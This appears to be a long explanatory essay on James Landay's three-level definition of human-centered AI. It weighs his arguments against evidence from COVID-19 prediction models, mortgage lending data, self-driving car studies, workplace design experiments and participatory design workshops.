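# James Landay's case for human-centered AI design

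## What does Landay mean by human-centered AI?

James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, calls AI human-centered if its makers study and involve users, affected communities and society from the start of a project. Applying AI to a worthy area such as health or education, which people often call "AI for good", does not meet that standard by itself. Landay works in human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies and designs how people use computers. He co-founded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) in 2019 and has been its sole director since 2026, when it merged with Stanford Data Science.

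### A designer of tools

Landay came to AI through design. In McKinsey's *The case for human-centered AI*, an undated interview given when he was HAI's co-director, he said he does not create algorithms but has used AI in perhaps 75 to 80 percent of the systems he has built. Two of his early projects explain much of his later view.

SILK (Sketching Interfaces Like Krazy) was Landay's doctoral project at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A designer drew a screen layout by hand on an electronic tablet and could then try out the sketched buttons, menus and scroll bars. Research had shown that people became less innovative once they began designing on computers. In Stanford HAI's profile *James Landay* (2024), he explained that an informal drawing keeps people focused on the big idea, when they might otherwise fuss over fonts, colors and exact positions.

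UbiFit came out of Landay's lab at the University of Washington, where he taught from 2003 to 2013. A pager-sized device tracked the owner's exercise, and a garden on their phone screen grew flowers as they met their goals. UbiFit used machine learning to detect whether the person was running, cycling or using a stair climber. The recognition software was advanced for its time, but it addressed the ordinary human problem of giving up on exercise.

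Both projects belong to the HCI tradition of user-centered design. Designers first observe and interview the people who have a problem, and start building only when they understand it. They then give users rough versions to try, watch where the users get stuck, and revise. Engineers have typically done the opposite, according to the summary of *James Landay*, a podcast episode with him.

When HAI began, Landay insisted on "human-centered" in its name. He took the term from his own field, which is also called "human-centered computing". Colleagues interpreted it in different ways, and at first he thought they should use it as they liked, but he later decided that HAI would be more effective with a shared definition. Stanford HAI's profile gives two examples of work that he would not call human-centered. One is an AI researcher who picks a topic such as health without considering doctors, patients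 or society at large. The other is a sociologist who studies an algorithm's effect on workers only after it is in use. Her research is about people, but it starts too late to change the design.

### Interfaces and augmentation

Landay's early writing for the institute was mostly about interfaces. In *Smart Interfaces for Human-Centered AI* (2019), an essay on HAI's website, he argued that people's relationship with AI depends as much on the interface as on what the AI can do.

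Landay models his approach on that of Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute. In the mainframe era, users submitted code, waited for the result, and started again if it was wrong. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated a screen with responsive text and graphics that a person controlled with a wooden mouse. Researchers at Xerox PARC extended these ideas into the first graphical user interface, and Apple and Microsoft brought such interfaces to a mass audience in the 1980s. In Landay's reading, Engelbart cared less about computers than about the people they could empower, and wanted to augment human intelligence. Landay set the same goal of augmentation for AI, meaning that it should help people do tasks better instead of doing the tasks for them.

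Landay complained that computing systems often made people choose between manual tools that left every decision to them and full automation that shut them out. He wanted something in between, closer to a conversation partner. Amazon's Alexa could order a rug if someone gave it clear instructions, but it could not handle a person pointing across the room and asking what another rug like that one would cost. Landay called for new metaphors that would do for AI what the desktop and windows had done for personal computers, and for design patterns that combine voice, gesture and touch. He also wanted guidelines for when to use those patterns and formal ways to evaluate intelligent interfaces.

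AI models have become far more capable since 2019, but the interface problem persists. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Landay co-wrote, starts from two gaps that the design theorist Don Norman described in 1988. In the "gulf of execution", users cannot work out how to make a system do what they want. In the "gulf of evaluation", they cannot interpret what it has done. Language models add a "gulf of envisioning" between what users intend and the prompts they write. Users leave out detail, get poor answers and cannot see how their wording led to them. Some of the underlying studies date from 2023 and 2024 and so concern older models, but Landay has kept to his position. *Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), an HAI report for companies, which Landay also co-wrote,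 suggests that interaction design may bring greater returns than incremental improvements to a model.

In the 2019 essay, Landay hoped that AI would be good for society, but he gave people other than the user no part in the design. He was still using the essay's title in April 2021, for a talk at Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with James Landay* (2021).

### Three levels and three tasks

The wider definition was in place by November 2022. Landay presented it at HAI's fall conference that month, which Shana Lynch wrote up in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022). Two months later he defined the levels in the abstract for an online talk, TU Wien's *AI For Good Isn't Good Enough* (2023). With the groups of people filled in from his later talks, the scheme looks like this:

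| Level | Whom designers consider | What designers do |
|---|---|---|
| User | People who operate the system | Start from their needs and abilities, and improve the design through repeated testing with them |
| Community | People who do not use the system but feel its effects | Engage them in the early stages through participatory design, in which they help shape the system |
| Society | A whole population, such as a city or region | Forecast what wide adoption would do, and act on the forecast throughout the project |

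When an AI system helps doctors write clinical notes, the doctors are its users. Ziems and colleagues point out that the system also affects patients, who never touch it, and possibly families, insurers and hospital administrators. These people belong to Landay's community level. A society-level question would be what happens to medical records, or to doctors' skills, if most hospitals adopt such a system.

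The levels apply to finding problems, developing solutions and evaluating systems. In *"AI for Good" Isn't Good Enough*, the slides of a February 2024 talk, Landay (2024) says human-centered AI comes down to "who we study" in these three tasks. In a May 2025 talk, he spoke of "who we study and who we involve", as the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI reported in *Reimagining AI design for a more human-centered future* (2025). Landay (2025) kept the shorter wording in course slides from that November. The longer wording is better because a researcher can study people without giving them any say.

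A project can do well on some of the nine combinations of level and task and badly on others. If the team behind the note-taking system interviewed doctors, built what they asked for, and measured the minutes it saved them, that would be thorough user-centered design. But patients might have raised a different problem at the outset, such as errors in their records, and would judge the finished system by a different measure. Landay told McKinsey that talking to the wider community may show designers that some of its members should be users too.

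The society level differs from the other levels because nobody can interview a whole region or run a usability test on it. In his 2022 remarks on self-driving cars, Landay suggested consulting transportation experts instead. In that example, design at the society level relies on specialists' forecasts about people, and those people have less say than they do at the community level.

Stanford HAI's 2024 profile mentions an "upcoming paper" on the definition, but no such paper appears to have followed, and the fullest statements remain talks and slides. This leaves open practical questions, such as which outsiders to consult when the possible list has no end. The closest answer is in the survey by Ziems and colleagues, who sort people differently, into data workers, model developers, end users and indirect stakeholders. They offer no formula for choosing among the indirect stakeholders, but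 they advise designers to consider who lacks representation in design decisions, whom the system is most likely to harm, and who might benefit in unplanned ways.

### Why user-centered design is not enough for AI

Landay gives two reasons for treating AI differently from earlier software. The first is that its behavior is harder to predict. Conventional programs are largely deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. He told McKinsey that AI systems use probabilistic models and can return different results for the same input, which makes them harder to design and their errors harder to guard against.

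His other reason is that AI systems have "many more side effects than traditional computing systems", as he said in a talk reported by MBZUAI. These affect other people in the user's community and entire societies. As a successful system spreads, effects that looked trivial in a pilot can come to matter across a society.

These reasons support different conclusions. Unpredictable output calls for more testing and better interfaces, which a good user-centered team could supply. Only the effects on non-users require design at the community and society levels. Other software has such effects too, and HCI researchers were writing about indirect stakeholders in the 1990s. Landay's claim is therefore one of degree. It is most convincing for systems that many people adopt or that make decisions about third parties, and much less so for a tool that helps one person sort holiday photos.

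Landay has a point about current practice. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) sets his three levels beside other definitions of human-centered AI and finds that the definitions vary widely. For language models and dialogue agents, however, appeals to human-centeredness have converged on collecting feedback from individual users, which is the narrowest of Landay's three levels.

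### Interdisciplinary teams from the start

Landay said in the talk at MBZUAI that computer scientists have "no training to think about community or society". He wants teams that also include designers, social scientists, humanists and experts in the relevant field, such as medicine or law. The TU Wien abstract adds community members. According to Stanford HAI, he said at the 2022 conference that these experts must be "true partners on a project from the start".

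Landay wants ethicists and social scientists on product teams "from the start" because of how power works inside companies. Many companies have a responsible-AI group or safety team, mainly engineers, that checks a product before release. By then there is a strong incentive to ship, and he told McKinsey that these teams lack the "social capital" to stop it. He argues that an ethicist or social scientist who has been on the product team all along will find problems earlier, when they are easier to fix, and that colleagues will be more inclined to listen. This is plausible, but in the interview he offered it as an observation and cited no study.

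HAI applies the idea to its internal research grants. Landay said that the sole criterion is whether a project brings together people from different schools or departments. He admits that this causes some friction. On a project with an English professor and a medical school colleague, he found that they did not mean the same thing by "pilot study".

Landay calls for interdisciplinary teams, and *Enabling Human-Centered AI* (Xu and Gao, 2023) also makes them part of its framework. Zhao and colleagues' advice to businesses is narrower. They tell companies to share oversight among product, business, design, research, legal and risk staff. Their list doesn't explicitly include humanists or community members, although they recommend involving affected communities in creating data.

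### Shneiderman and other predecessors

The best-known rival definition comes from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who also spoke at the 2022 conference. His main concern is control. In a 1997 debate with Pattie Maes of MIT, he argued for software that people could understand and direct, while she wanted software agents that take the initiative because they know a user's interests. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, he extended his argument to modern AI and called for "greater human control of ever-increasing automation". One of his examples is the digital camera, which contains a good deal of AI but still lets photographers get the picture they want. He also asks for activity logs like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can study failures.

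Landay and Shneiderman both want AI to augment people, and both reject the idea that more automation must mean less control. Both also care about process. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) describes Shneiderman's version as both a process of iterative refinement and a kind of product that improves human performance while preserving the user's control. But Shneiderman would first ask whether the doctor can understand, direct and correct the note-taking system, while Landay would also ask whether anyone had talked to the patients. A system with a fully informed doctor in charge could therefore pass Shneiderman's test but fail Landay's because nobody had consulted the patients.

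Landay and Shneiderman also differ on style. Landay's 2019 essay looked forward to an interface like a conversation partner, and his 2025 slides added a line on collaboration between humans and agents. Shneiderman prefers visible controls and expects "supertools" and "active appliances" to win out over machines that act as teammates or partners.

On a slide in the 2024 deck, Landay credits other related work, in an order that matches his levels. For users, he lists HCI and design in general, and "Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction", in which Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft collected advice on matters such as setting expectations and handling errors. For communities, he lists *Value Sensitive Design* by Batya Friedman and David Hendry, who treat human values as design requirements and count people who never use a system among its stakeholders. He also lists *Design Justice*, in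 which Sasha Costanza-Chock argues that marginalized communities should lead the design of what affects them. For society, he lists *Algorithms of Oppression*, Safiya Noble's study of racism and sexism in search engine results.

The participatory techniques are even older. *Participatory AI* (2025) traces them to Scandinavian workplace struggles over automation, which raised questions including who owned the work and what values the machines embodied. Landay's definition is somewhat less radical. He asks designers to engage communities early but does not say what they should do if a community objects, whereas Costanza-Chock would let the community lead.

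Each level has its own literature, and other writers have also proposed schemes with several levels. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), for example, describes individual, organizational, ecosystem and societal levels. Landay's contribution is to require a project to address all three of his levels together, so that forecasts about society inform decisions about what to build while those decisions are still open. Noble's book analyzes search engines already in use, but Landay wants design teams to have that kind of analysis before launch.

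The method for designing human-centered AI is still unfinished. In November 2022, Landay told a conference that the field was in the "early days" of finding the right design processes, as The Stanford Daily reported, and he used nearly the same words in May 2025. In an interview at Davos (BCG, 2026), he still described a new design process as something "that we can develop". His interim advice in 2025 was to start by going to the community beyond the direct users.

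## Why does he say that good intentions are not enough?

In his talk "'AI for Good' Isn't Good Enough", Landay argues that choosing a worthy area does not ensure that AI will do good. He told McKinsey that people who run such a project in a "technology-centered way" are less likely to achieve the good they intend. In his November 2025 slides, he adds that recognizing AI's impact is not enough either, and illustrates this with a generated picture of a "tech bro" watching through a telescope as an asteroid hits the Earth.

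Pieced together from the slides and interviews, his argument runs like this:

1. AI experts choose an area where their work could matter, such as health or education.
2. Often the AI fails, or it works but solves the wrong problem.
3. If the makers notice the harm only after release, people have already suffered it and repairs cost more.
4. Makers who study users, communities and society from the start have a better chance of a good result.
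5. Safety teams that check a finished product lack the standing to stop its release, so their expertise belongs inside the original team.

Landay promises only that early involvement improves the odds of a good outcome. Stories of failed projects can show that well-meant AI goes wrong, but showing that early involvement helps would require comparing projects that had it with similar projects that did not, and his slides contain no such comparison.

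### The COVID-19 models

At HAI's 2022 conference, Landay used COVID-19 models as an example of AI failing in a worthy area. He said AI experts had created hundreds of models to diagnose the disease and predict patients' risk. In its report on the talk, The Stanford Daily added that a review of 232 such models had found none fit for clinical use.

For that review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) screened 37,421 titles and found 169 studies that described the 232 models. Of the models, 118 were for diagnosis, 107 predicted how a patient's illness would develop, and seven estimated risk in the general population. The reviewers graded each model with PROBAST, a standard tool for judging whether flaws in a study make a model look better than it is. They rated 226 models at high risk of bias and the other six at unclear risk.

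A high risk of bias means that a model will probably do worse on new patients than its makers reported, though it does not prove that the model fails. The reviewers could not recommend any model for widespread use, but they called two promising. Both used large samples, of 11,672 and 35,463 people, while the median model had 338. Later work was little better. Links Medicus' *Updated systematic review and critical appraisal* (2022) quotes a count that Gary Collins, one of the reviewers, gave from the review's final version, in which 545 of 606 prognostic models were at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk.

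Most of the causes were statistical. The reviewers found a high risk of bias in the analysis of 94 percent of the models. Many teams had too few patients, which encourages overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its sample. Some left out patients still in hospital when the study ended, and others picked unsuitable people as the healthy comparison group. Twenty-nine models had adequate data and study design and had problems only in the analysis, so a good statistician would have helped those teams more than a panel of patients.

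Other findings come closer to Landay's diagnosis. The reviewers could not tell what care setting 75 of the models were meant for, or which patients 27 of them were meant for. Wynants and colleagues advise developers to begin with a setting where a prediction meets a clinical need, much as in user-centered design. A doctor on the team from the start might have insisted on this. But the review offers no evidence about the community or society levels, and its models include simple scoring rules as well as deep learning, so it covers more than AI in the usual sense. The reviewers acknowledge that the early teams worked under severe time pressure. The review is good evidence that well-meant models often disappoint, but weaker evidence that the wrong design process was to blame.

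### The mortgage figures

The Stanford Daily's report also gives an example of algorithmic bias, though it does not explicitly attribute it to Landay. In 2019, mortgage lenders were 80 percent more likely to deny Black applicants, and 70 percent more likely to deny Native American applicants, than similar White applicants. The figures come from the news organization The Markup, whose reporters analyzed 2.4 million applications with a regression that included race, income, debt and 14 other variables (Martinez, 2021, *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*).

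The data cannot show whether AI made these decisions. Lenders run most applications through automated underwriting software, but the public records leave out its result, and lenders can override it. The records also omit credit scores, which was the industry's main objection to the findings. Martinez told Marketplace (2021) that biased algorithms were one cause of the disparities, but that there was still "a human element".

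Three Federal Reserve economists, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), later had access to the confidential records, which include the software's recommendations and the credit scores. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* explains that the software gives a recommendation and a human underwriter makes the final decision. In 2018 and 2019, lenders denied Black applicants about 9 percentage points more often than White applicants. Taking the software's recommendations into account reduced the gap to 4.3 points, and adding credit scores, debts and other risk factors reduced it to 2. The economists think that risks they could not observe explain at least part of the remaining gap.

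People made the lending decisions, and most of the gap between Black and White applicants reflects differences in measured credit risk, but this does not show that the software is fair. Although the software cannot use race, the gap would still have been about 9 points if lenders had followed it every time. Black applicants' credit scores were about 40 points lower on average, and Bhutta and colleagues note that earlier discrimination, for example in hiring, may have contributed to such differences. They tested whether lenders treat applicants with the same risk factors differently, but not whether every risk factor is fair to use.

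A detail in their paper would support Landay's case better than the headline figures. During the years they studied, Fannie Mae's underwriting software, the most widely used, did not consider applicants' rent payment history, which Fannie Mae added later. Designers who had talked early on to renters with little other credit history might well have heard about the omission.

### Harm that comes to light late

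Landay uses computer vision as an example of problems discovered late. Several companies released systems that could not recognize Black women, or people of color in general. He told McKinsey that these problems "weren't that hard to fix in the end", but the companies did not find them until they had released the systems and critics had publicly shamed them. Some companies fixed the problems immediately, and others fought the criticism. The example does not fit well with his claim that late repairs are much more expensive, because the repair seems to have been fairly easy in this case. The greater harm was to the people the systems had failed.

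Fixing a system can't always undo the harm it has caused. At the 2022 conference, Saleema Amershi of Microsoft described a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and the company apologized only after police had arrested and questioned him.

Jodi Forlizzi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the same conference about workers whom designers had overlooked. Her team studies automation in hospitality with the labor union Unite Here. One casino had replaced its bartenders with automated systems. According to Stanford HAI, the cocktail servers complained that the drinks were poor, the machine was slow, and they had to send in smaller orders to avoid contamination. They also earned fewer tips.

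The servers placed orders with the machine, so they were arguably its users, and an ordinary test on a busy night would have exposed the slow service. Lost tips are harder to spot. The servers lose that money and it does not appear in the casino's accounts, so a designer would probably learn of the loss only by asking. Forlizzi blamed hasty design and even less thought about rollout, training and the effect on the workforce. She also warned against seeing technology only as harmful to workers, and wants to compare minimal deployments with more robust ones. Of these examples, her account best fits Landay's argument, although it consists of complaints at one casino, and the casino was not trying to do good.

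Putting ethicists and social scientists on the product team, as Landay proposes, should reveal such problems earlier, but it may not give anyone the authority to act on them. An ethicist on the team may answer to the manager who wants to ship the product, and colleagues' trust doesn't give the ethicist the power to halt a release. An outside reviewer with a formal veto could halt it but might arrive too late to change the design. A company can have both, and Landay seems to allow for this. In his talk at MBZUAI he asked for attention to ethics "before, during and after" development, and he also looks to legal liability to make companies careful.

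### The self-driving car at three levels

Landay explains his three levels with a self-driving car. At the user level, designers consider what the driver needs to see on the console. At the community level, they make sure the car works for pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who have to share the road with it. At the society level, they ask what would happen to a city or region if such cars became common.

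A self-driving car can do well at one level and badly at another. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026) grants that self-driving cars address many of today's traffic dangers, which helps cyclists and pedestrians, but warns that they could make American streets even more car-dominated.

In 2022 Landay cited an unnamed Texas study which predicted that self-driving cars would worsen congestion as people moved farther from work. Two studies from the University of Texas at Austin fit that description. One of them, *Anticipating land-use impacts of self-driving vehicles in the Austin, Texas, region* (Wellik and Kockelman, 2020), simulated where households would live over 27 years. It assumed that people would mind travel time half as much once they no longer had to drive. In the simulation, households moved outward, the average commute took 8.1 percent longer, and the number of households with a commute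 of over an hour each way rose by a third.

In *How Will Self-Driving Vehicles Affect U.S. Megaregion Traffic?*, Huang, Kockelman and Quarles (2020) simulated traffic in 2040 across the region that contains Houston, Dallas-Fort Worth, San Antonio and Austin. Vehicle miles rose by 47 percent, and the share of road links over capacity rose from 4.6 to 9.6 percent. In their model, people travel to more distant destinations but do not move home, so the Austin study matches Landay's description more closely.

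These results depend heavily on their assumptions. Huang and colleagues assumed 15 percent more trips. Wellik and Kockelman left out the possibility that shared self-driving cars would make city centers more attractive because people would no longer need a parking space. They cite a survey of people likely to move, in which 15 percent expected self-driving cars to lead them to live closer to the center and only 10 percent expected to move farther out.

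More recent research mostly finds the same effect, but smaller. According to Streetsblog USA, a University of Texas at Arlington review of 26 earlier studies found an average increase of about 6 percent in vehicle miles, and sharing the cars did not remove the problem. In UTA's *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (2026), one of the university's researchers asks where commuters will send their cars when they don't need them. Cars that drive home empty or look for other riders could put new pressure on the roads.

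But a Southern Methodist University study suggests that driverless cars could reduce congestion around Dallas. KERA News' *Driverless cars are driving change beyond the roadways* (2026) explains that cars that communicate with each other can hold a steady speed, which avoids the jams that form for no visible reason when people brake and accelerate. More miles need not mean more congestion if the same road can carry more cars. *The Applications of GIS based Megaregion Transportation Planning Model* (2024) found that congestion in Texas grew in urban areas, where demand was already high, and fell outside them.

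Landay wants teams to act on a forecast while they can still change course. This is difficult in society-level design because the experts he would consult disagree about how large the effect is and, in some places, about its direction. Transportation experts may also miss what the public worries about most. In a 2026 national survey by UC San Diego, about 85 percent of Americans said that widespread self-driving cars would cost jobs in ride-hailing and delivery, and over 46 percent said the cars would widen the income gap.

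Landay's slides on the car end with the question "Build better public transit instead?" The question is a good one, because a society-level review is of little use if it can never advise against building something. But a car company does not control a transit budget. If it gave up on self-driving cars, its investors would be more likely to fund a competitor than a bus network. Cities and states decide on transit, and the remedies that Huang and colleagues mention, such as congestion pricing, would also require government action.

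The company does control its own service, so it can encourage shared rides and limit empty driving. In Wellik and Kockelman's scenario with widespread ride-sharing, commutes grew by 3.5 percent, less than half the increase without it, though they also assumed that riders who share would mind travel time more. Landay's question is therefore most useful to a city, a public research funder or a university, which can choose between the two.

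### Will AI replace radiologists?

Landay illustrates the mistake of solving the wrong problem with a quotation from Curt Langlotz, a radiologist and AI researcher at Stanford, who says that "Will AI replace radiologists?" is the wrong question and that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't. The quotation was already in the slides for Landay's TU Wien talk in January 2023. By November 2025 he had added a line beneath it about collaboration between humans and agents.

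According to the slogan, doctors with AI will outcompete doctors without it. This assumes that a doctor will still be needed. Recent results support the prediction but make the assumption less certain.

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent.

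A doctor who refuses to use such a system seems likely to fall behind, as Langlotz predicted. But these scores compare AI working alone with doctors working without it, so they don't measure how much a doctor adds. With a gap this wide, a generalist who overruled the system on a hard case would often replace a right answer with a wrong one. The study did not test radiologists, who specialize in reading images, and diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work. If one radiologist with AI can do the work of three, the slogan could come true, with those who use AI replacing those who don't, and most of the jobs would still disappear.

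In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) make a better case for augmentation because they treat it as a choice about what to build. They argue that AI can develop in different directions and that too much research goes into automating all human labor. They accept that automation is sometimes good and that theirs is a minority position.

One of their proposals is the "white box" agent, which shows its sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties so that a person can step in while it works. They ask readers to imagine that open-source software had never existed and that developers had trained coding agents to produce finished programs with no readable code. They think such agents would have replaced software engineers, whereas agents that write readable code amplify what engineers can do. Medicine, law and many other professions have no comparable public record of each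 step of the work, so AI developers would have to collect one.

A diagnostic system built this way would let a doctor question why it ordered a test or ruled out a disease. That would be augmentation in Landay's sense only if the doctor could tell good reasoning from bad in cases where the system is usually right and the doctor usually wrong. Researchers could check this by adding a third group, of doctors who work with the system, to a study like Microsoft's and seeing whether they do better than the system does alone.

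## What does the method look like in practice, and does it work?

In his talks, Landay illustrates human-centered AI with research on a building that senses how its occupants are doing and responds to them. He and his colleagues have worked on parts of this idea since 2018.

### The mood-sensing office

Landay's 2019 essay for Stanford HAI was mainly about interfaces, and it opened with an imaginary office. The office detects a worker's posture, tone of voice and breathing, works out their mood, and gradually changes the light and sound. The changes might calm the worker when they are stressed or make them more creative during a lull. Landay called this "a glimpse of the true potential of AI".

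Ali Alkhatib, then a PhD student in Stanford's HCI group, where Landay is a professor, soon published a reply. He described a similar office from the point of view of someone who doesn't control it. In this office, the employer tunes the lights to interfere with workers' melatonin, so they stay alert all day and go home drained. Software reads their eye movements for signs of "narcissism" or "psychopathy", and the results decide their careers. Alkhatib accepted that Landay sincerely believed in his own version. But he thought it would appeal mostly to people whose jobs had never involved much surveillance or punishment, unlike delivery workers who have to urinate in bottles. He also mentioned teachers in West Virginia who had pushed back when their employer wanted to track them.

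Alkhatib also objected to the institute itself. He argued that human-centered design starts with people and uses whatever solution suits their problem, whereas an institute that starts with AI has already chosen the solution and will always find reasons to develop more of it. He therefore called HAI "AI-centered". He wanted HAI to reconsider leaders with a vested interest in AI's spread, and to listen to the marginalized people its systems would affect. He did not want to keep AI out of society.

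The objection to the institute is easier to answer. A surgery department studies operations and can still find that one does no good. HAI could likewise show that it is not AI-centered by sometimes concluding that a problem doesn't need AI. The objection about employers is harder to answer, because the pleasant office and the oppressive one could use the same sensors, and the difference is who controls them and whether the workers can say no.

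### Do better rooms reduce stress?

In his January 2023 talk for TU Wien, Landay gave three steps towards buildings that support wellbeing: establish the science, design adaptations, and understand the privacy constraints.

The main study for the first step is a laboratory experiment reported in *Physical workplaces and human well-being* (Douglas, Murnane and colleagues, 2022), which Landay co-authored. In a pilot survey in January 2018, before the essay and Alkhatib's reply, the researchers showed 272 people pictures of workplaces online. Natural materials and windows were associated with a stronger sense of belonging, more confidence about work, and more concern for the environment. The researchers then wanted to know whether real rooms had the same effects as pictures.

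They brought 413 Stanford staff, graduate students and other affiliates into two former offices between May 2019 and March 2020. (Landay's slides give the number as 412.) The rooms varied in three ways, which made eight combinations:

- The furniture and decor were mostly stained wood or mostly white plastic laminate.
- The room had a window with a view of trees and sky, or drywall covered the window.
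- Three framed photographs showed people of various races and genders, or only white men.

Each participant spent about half an hour in a single room. The researchers said the study was about professional development, although more than a third of participants guessed afterwards that it was about stress. Participants completed a stressful task, creativity tests and questionnaires, and could give money to an environmental cause. A wristband measured changes in how well their skin conducted electricity, a physical sign of stress.

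The table gives the average scores for stress. Lower is better, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Wood / plastic | Window / no window | Diverse photos / white men only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in self-reported stress | 1.89 / 2.30 | 2.16 / 2.04 | 1.88 / 2.31 |
| Increase in negative arousal (feeling agitated in a bad way) | 0.95 / 1.21* | 0.93 / 1.23* | 1.01 / 1.14 |
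| Skin response during the task | 0.017 / 0.023* | 0.019 / 0.021 | 0.019 / 0.020 |

Wood therefore helped on two of these measures and a window helped on one. The effects were small, each accounting for roughly 1 or 2 percent of the variation in scores. For negative arousal, either improvement alone seemed to be enough, since a window helped in the plastic room and wood helped in the windowless one. The differences in self-reported stress for wood and for diverse photos just missed statistical significance.

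None of the three features had a significant overall effect on belonging, creativity, environmental concern or donations. Some subgroups did differ; white men, for example, scored higher on one creativity test in the wooden rooms. But a study with this many comparisons will usually produce a few such results by chance, and the main findings call for the same caution. Douglas and colleagues tested three features against eleven outcomes, and three of those 33 tests were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. Those three results are somewhat more credible because they all concerned stress and went in the direction the researchers had registered in advance.

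Later studies give the stress result some support. Billington Lab's *New paper in Building and Environment* describes an online replication in which natural materials again reduced stress. Windows also reduced stress and increased belonging, and diverse decor improved creativity. *Impact of windows, natural materials, and diverse representations in built environments*, by Altaf, Tavakoli and colleagues, reports that windows also increased belonging among 237 people tested in virtual reality. The physical rooms had shown no effect of windows on belonging or of diverse photos on creativity, so those benefits may depend on how people experience the room.

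The rooms in the laboratory study didn't sense or adapt to anyone's mood. The study supports the premise that surroundings affect stress, but it doesn't show that an AI system could improve on a well-furnished room. Douglas and colleagues recommend wooden tables, organic fabrics and similar finishes as straightforward changes for architects. This partly answers Alkhatib's charge that the institute is AI-centered, since Landay's team found and published a remedy that needs no AI.

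In his slides, Landay nevertheless moves from the experiment to using AI to measure wellbeing, with data from the building, people's personal devices and their own reports. His list of outcomes includes stress, belonging, physical activity and productivity. An employer might well pursue productivity at the expense of the others.

After the experiment, Douglas and colleagues asked the participants about privacy at work. Most trusted Stanford with their personal information and did not think it watched them closely, but 88 percent did not want their employer to monitor them. When the researchers described a work computer that might sense a person's emotional state, most participants were concerned, especially about who could see the information. Staff worried about this significantly more than students did. The office in Landay's essay depends on that kind of sensing, and many of the people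 likely to work there would object to it even if they trusted their employer.

### Why consent is "only user-centered"

Landay treats such worries as legitimate. On a slide about privacy research for the building, he lists assessments with stakeholders, opt-in studies, and data security as safeguards. He adds that "this is only user-centered".

In the same TU Wien slides, Landay names building residents and management as users, then looks beyond them to visitors, delivery workers and food vendors who work outside. Microphones and cameras may record a courier in the lobby who has never signed a consent form. Landay also includes people with invisible disabilities or marginalized identities that they don't wish to disclose. A system that reads breathing or posture might reveal a condition that someone has kept from their manager, and opting out might not protect them if colleagues wonder why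 they did. At the society level, he is concerned with privilege, meaning who gets to use "these fancy buildings" at all.

This list includes many people whom the 2019 essay left out. But it puts residents and management together at the user level, and Alkhatib's main worry was a conflict between people at that level. Workers and managers both use the office, but managers can fire workers. Landay's three levels sort people by how directly they deal with a system, not by how much power they have over it, so a team could consult every group on the slide and still miss the most important conflict between them.

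### The workshop

Landay's group uses a workshop to find out what people outside the design team might worry about. Nava Haghighi, Matthew Jörke and colleagues presented it at the Designing Interactive Systems conference in 2023. Participants come from different backgrounds, and most need no technical training. They imagine what a technology might do to them and then change the technology.

The workshop teaches "implication design", which means building a product's ethical implications into the product itself, so that it warns people about a harm or protects them from it. Landay's example of protection is Alias, a device that Bjørn Karmann and Tore Knudsen made in 2018. It sits on top of a smart speaker and interferes with the microphones, so the speaker can't listen until its owner wants it to. The owner can see the protection and doesn't have to trust a privacy policy.

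Estrada and colleagues (2024) adapted the workshop for older adults in *They Make Us Old Before We're Old*, which Landay also co-authored. They chose a voice assistant for health care at home, which raises many of the same problems as the sensing office. Participants had to imagine a device that talks like a person, asks health questions on behalf of their doctor, passes on what it learns, and keeps them company.

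After a warm-up, the workshop has three rounds:

1. **Anticipation.** Teams choose a setting and list ways to use the device there. They swap lists, and each team votes for the best idea on another team's list. They then think of good and bad consequences, with a set of prompt cards to help them. Their answers become a new deck of cards.
2. **Implication design.** Teams take the bad consequences and use craft materials to build changes to the device. The facilitators set constraints, such as adding something to the device or to the body.
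3. **Action.** Participants play a role-playing game with the deck. One draws a good consequence and a bad one, and the group decides which of the two would matter more to each person involved. Everyone then designs a change that keeps the benefit and warns about or prevents the harm.

The original workshop took six hours in one day. So and colleagues spent four months adapting it with a senior center in San Francisco's Tenderloin, a neighborhood with high rates of poverty and a long history of LGBTQ+ advocacy. They split it into four 90-minute sessions, enlarged the print and simplified the language. Thirteen people took part, with an average age of 70, and all who gave their income lived on less than $50,000 a year. Ten attended every session. The participants made more than 50 prototypes.

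The warm-up was about "Toilet Buddy", a smart toilet that monitors nutrition and stress and is always ready to chat. People gasped or laughed, and one shouted "Too much information!" When a facilitator asked them for an idea that would get them thrown out of the senior center, one man said he would take a hammer to the toilet, and another participant made a model sledgehammer. They then designed passwords, walls to keep the data in, and a wand to flush away traces of drug use before the toilet could analyze them.

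Some of them also saw uses for it in situations where a machine might be less embarrassing than a person. A woman in a wheelchair thought a device could check whether she had changed her undergarments that day. A man liked the idea of learning privately whether he needed a colonoscopy.

One participant said that many services for older people "make us old before we're old", and worried that his family might come to rely on the technology to look after him instead of doing it themselves. A usability test would probably have missed this, because the problem he foresaw would come from a device that worked well.

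For the voice assistant, the participants wanted to control who learned what. One, quoted in Landay's November 2025 slides, proposed different levels of access for the doctor, nurses, building security, family and friends. Another designed a blue button to help a panicking user breathe calmly, a red one to "stop everything", and a yellow one to resume.

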